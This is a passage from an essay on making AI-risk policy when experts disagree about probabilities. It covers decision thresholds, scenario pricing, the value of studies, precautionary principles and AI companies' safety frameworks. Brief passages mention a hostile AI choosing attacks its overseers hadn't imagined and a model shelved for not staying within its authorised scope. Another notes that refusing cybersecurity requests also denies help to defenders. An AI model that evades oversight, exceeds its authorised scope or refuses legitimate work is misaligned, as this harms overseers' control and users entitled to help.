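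But the choice of standard can decide the outcome. Suppose the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, as in the original example, and we accept an expected loss of up to 150 units. Doing nothing meets this standard if p is at most 15%, and the precaution meets it if p is at most about 16.6%. The precaution is therefore acceptable wherever doing nothing is, and in a few more cases, so we don't need weights to compare them. If we accept an expected loss of only 5 units, doing nothing meets the standard up to 0.5% and the precaution only up to about 0.44%. Surprisingly, the stricter standard favours doing nothing. We can meet it only if there is hardly any danger, and then the precaution is mostly a waste.

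A track record can't settle the matter either. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that these methods are new and that the decisions in question play out over very long periods, so the results aren't known yet.

### Futures that nobody listed

A plan that succeeds in every simulated future can still fail in one that nobody simulated. Robust decision-making offers some protection, because participants can add futures and analysts search for counterexamples. In a study of carbon taxes and subsidies that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, a search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a space far too large to explore fully. The last step in such a study is to search the rest of that space for cases that would overturn the result. But a computer can vary only the factors someone has put into the model. Few lists of AI futures written in 2023 are likely to have included anything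 like the attack on Hugging Face.

A plan that copes with many foreseen futures might also be more likely to avoid disaster in unforeseen ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but don't commit to it. It seems plausible for general preparations, such as being able to shut a system down quickly, but much less plausible for a filter that blocks one kind of request.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it a routine job to imagine disasters. It bases this on an American programme that gives insurers scenarios of terrorist attacks that have never happened. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

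For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. They would also track real incidents. The agency would combine the estimates for imagined and observed events, publish the story with the new total, and then write a story about another event not yet imagined.

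The expected yearly loss from a scenario is λ × ξ, where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is the average damage. If an analyst who doesn't take part has a probability π of thinking of it anyway, the analyst's estimate is too low on average by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, a disaster that happens once in a thousand years and does $50 billion in damage has an expected loss of $50 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it will, on average, leave $40 million a year out of the estimate.

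Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write the stories and another group, the underwriters, to estimate how probable they are. If a writer gets carried away, an underwriter who had no part in the story can give it a probability close to zero. This helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If both are too frightened, the process can make AI look intolerably dangerous, and someone who never heard the story may judge the risk better.

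The proposal doesn't yet include a price for any AI scenario, and underwriters would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than forecasters do. The agency would also have to keep scenarios from overlapping, or it would count the same disaster twice. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and that a hostile AI system might choose an attack its overseers hadn't imagined. Still, a badly priced scenario can be useful if it reveals a point where someone could intervene. In the subway scenario, that might be when the terrorist asks the AI system for help.

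### Paying to find out

People who can't agree on p may agree to pay for an answer. Suppose a study would reveal whether the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20% is right. If w is the weight on 20%, the formula for the study's value, which gives the earlier 0.44 units at equal weights, is:

value = 0.88 × (1 − w) if w is above 4.4%

value = 19 × w if w is below 4.4%

The first line applies to people who would otherwise take the precaution, and the second to people who would otherwise do nothing. The study is worth most, about 0.84 units, to someone whose w is 4.4%. If it costs 0.1 units, it is worth funding for anyone whose w is between about 0.5% and 89%. So a person who is 99% sure the sceptics are right and a person who is 80% sure the concerned group is right should both vote to fund it.

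Real studies can be wrong, and this can make them worthless. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it supports the sceptics, someone who started with equal weights still gives the concerned group's figure a weight of 20%, well above the 4.4% threshold. They will take the precaution whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing to them. Someone who started with a weight of 10% would lower it to 2.7% after the same result and decline the precaution, so the study is worth 0.25 units to them. The study would have to be right more than 95.6% of the time to be worth anything to the person with equal weights.

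No available study is that good. Answering even one of the best questions from the 2023 collaboration was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Studying e may be easier, since researchers can test whether a safeguard works without settling how dangerous AI is.

### Keeping options open

These figures assume that the answer arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the study takes a year, and that the precaution runs for ten years, with a tenth of its cost and a tenth of its benefit in each. The table compares four plans, including the 0.1 units for the study where there is one:

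| Plan | Gain if p = 0.12% | Gain if p = 20% | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it for ten years, without a study | −0.88 | 19 | 9.06 |
| Study first, then take it if needed | −0.10 | 17.0 | 8.45 |
| Take it now, study, and drop it if not needed | −0.19 | 18.9 | 9.36 |

Studying first is worse than never studying, because a year without protection loses 1.9 units if the concerned group is right. The last plan has the highest average. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.19 units, so people can prefer it without weighting the two estimates. Its advantage comes from the value of being able to stop, which economists call option value. Only someone who gives the concerned group's figure a weight below 4.4% should study first.

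The last plan depends on the government dropping the precaution if the sceptics turn out to be right. Agencies and companies that benefit from a rule often fight to keep it. One remedy is a law that expires after a fixed period unless legislators renew it, though that may let a useful precaution lapse just because they are busy.

Waiting can be as irreversible as acting. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one after thousands of people have downloaded it. If a government spends a year studying whether such models are dangerous, and companies release them in the meantime, it can no longer prevent their release. Holding them back for that year would let the government choose afterwards whether to allow them. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If it holds up a medical treatment, some patients may die before the treatment arrives.

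Recent proposals for AI regulation emphasise this ability to change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early, scale up their response and adapt quickly as conditions change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises governments not to rely on one forecast of progress through 2030, and to combine monitoring of AI capabilities with controls that depend on conditions. This is similar to the water agency's five-year checks, but AI may change so much in five months that even yearly checks would be too infrequent.

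### Precaution and its costs

Many laws and treaties include some form of the precautionary principle. In its weakest form, the principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to protect people from serious harm. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't specify how much protection to provide.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a more definite version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, is reasonable under certain conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

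- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

An AI catastrophe arguably meets the first and third conditions. The fourth excludes fanciful disasters, but people need at least a rough idea of probability to decide what is fanciful. A danger that many informed people put at several percent is presumably realistic, while the danger that we live in a computer simulation that will suddenly end probably isn't.

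Whether the second condition holds depends on the precaution. Running a safety test means giving up 1 unit, which is little compared with the 1,000 units at stake. A worldwide halt to AI could mean giving up new medicines and a lot of economic growth, which most people care about very much. On Gardiner's account, maximin may be reasonable for deciding on the test but not on the halt, even if both guard against the same catastrophe.

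The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that approves drugs slowly protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. A principle that rules out any policy with a serious possible harm would therefore rule out both slow and fast approval. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

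The same is true of AI. Releasing a powerful system might lead to disaster, while holding it back might delay a cure or let a more careless company take the lead. Gardiner's version can still give an answer if only one option's worst result is unacceptable, but not if both are, as they might be if the careless company would cause the same catastrophe. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the costs of preventing them.

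In the worked example, the 1 unit has to cover everything people lose through the precaution, not just government spending. The net gain is 100p minus that loss, so each additional unit of loss raises the action threshold by one percentage point. If the precaution also delays useful AI by three months, at 2 units a month, the total loss is 7 units and the threshold is 7%, which is higher than the expert panel's overall median of 5% for 2100. A person who supports the precaution at a loss of 1 unit could reasonably oppose it at 7 while being just as worried about AI.

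These losses are easy to forget, but they are also easy to exaggerate. If a cure arrives three months late, the loss is the suffering and death in those three months, not the cure's entire value. It also matters who bears the losses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. People who benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a danger they may not believe in.

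### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the published estimates as unreliable but still recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they see a use for checkable forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects.

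The precaution in the worked example fails their test, because it loses 0.88 units if p is 0.12%. But if the precaution were better computer security that also prevented ordinary theft worth 1 unit, its net gain would be 100p, which is positive however small p is. A sceptic and a pessimist could both vote for it without discussing extinction. Governments should look for measures like this first, since they avoid most of the problems described in the earlier sections, though they could still backfire.

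However, the test is too strict to apply to every policy. Homeowners have good reason to buy fire insurance, even though it wouldn't be worth buying if the risk of fire were negligible. Similarly, some precautions against AI are worth having only if the danger is substantial, and excluding them all in effect assumes that it isn't. A policy that passes the test may also be far too weak. If p is 20%, a free precaution that removes a tenth of the risk leaves 18%. So if policies should also make sense when the risk is high, as a reader suggested, it isn't enough for them to do some good.

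### What AI companies do when they are unsure

The leading AI companies have written rules that link safeguards to what a model can do, so their staff can apply them without agreeing on a probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, includes "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

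In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was at that level, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, a precaution that presumably also denies help to some people who defend networks.

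The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. Missing evidence therefore leads to more protection, whereas treating a danger as zero until it is proven would lead to less. But OpenAI wrote the rules, runs many of the tests and earns money from the models, so outsiders have reason to want their own evidence.

Anthropic has moved towards fewer firm commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This could be a sensible response to doubt about whether pausing reduces or increases risk, since a careful company that stops may only help its rivals. But the company might then continue when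 competition is making everyone less careful, and every company can offer the same excuse.

Companies still hold back particular models. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All of these decisions concern specific abilities or behaviour rather than the overall risk. A model can be at the Critical level in cybersecurity whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.12% or 20%. Engineers who disagree about that chance can still agree on whether a model broke into a test network. But they may disagree about how much delay and lost income the result justifies, because that depends partly on how likely they think such a break-in is to lead to something much worse.
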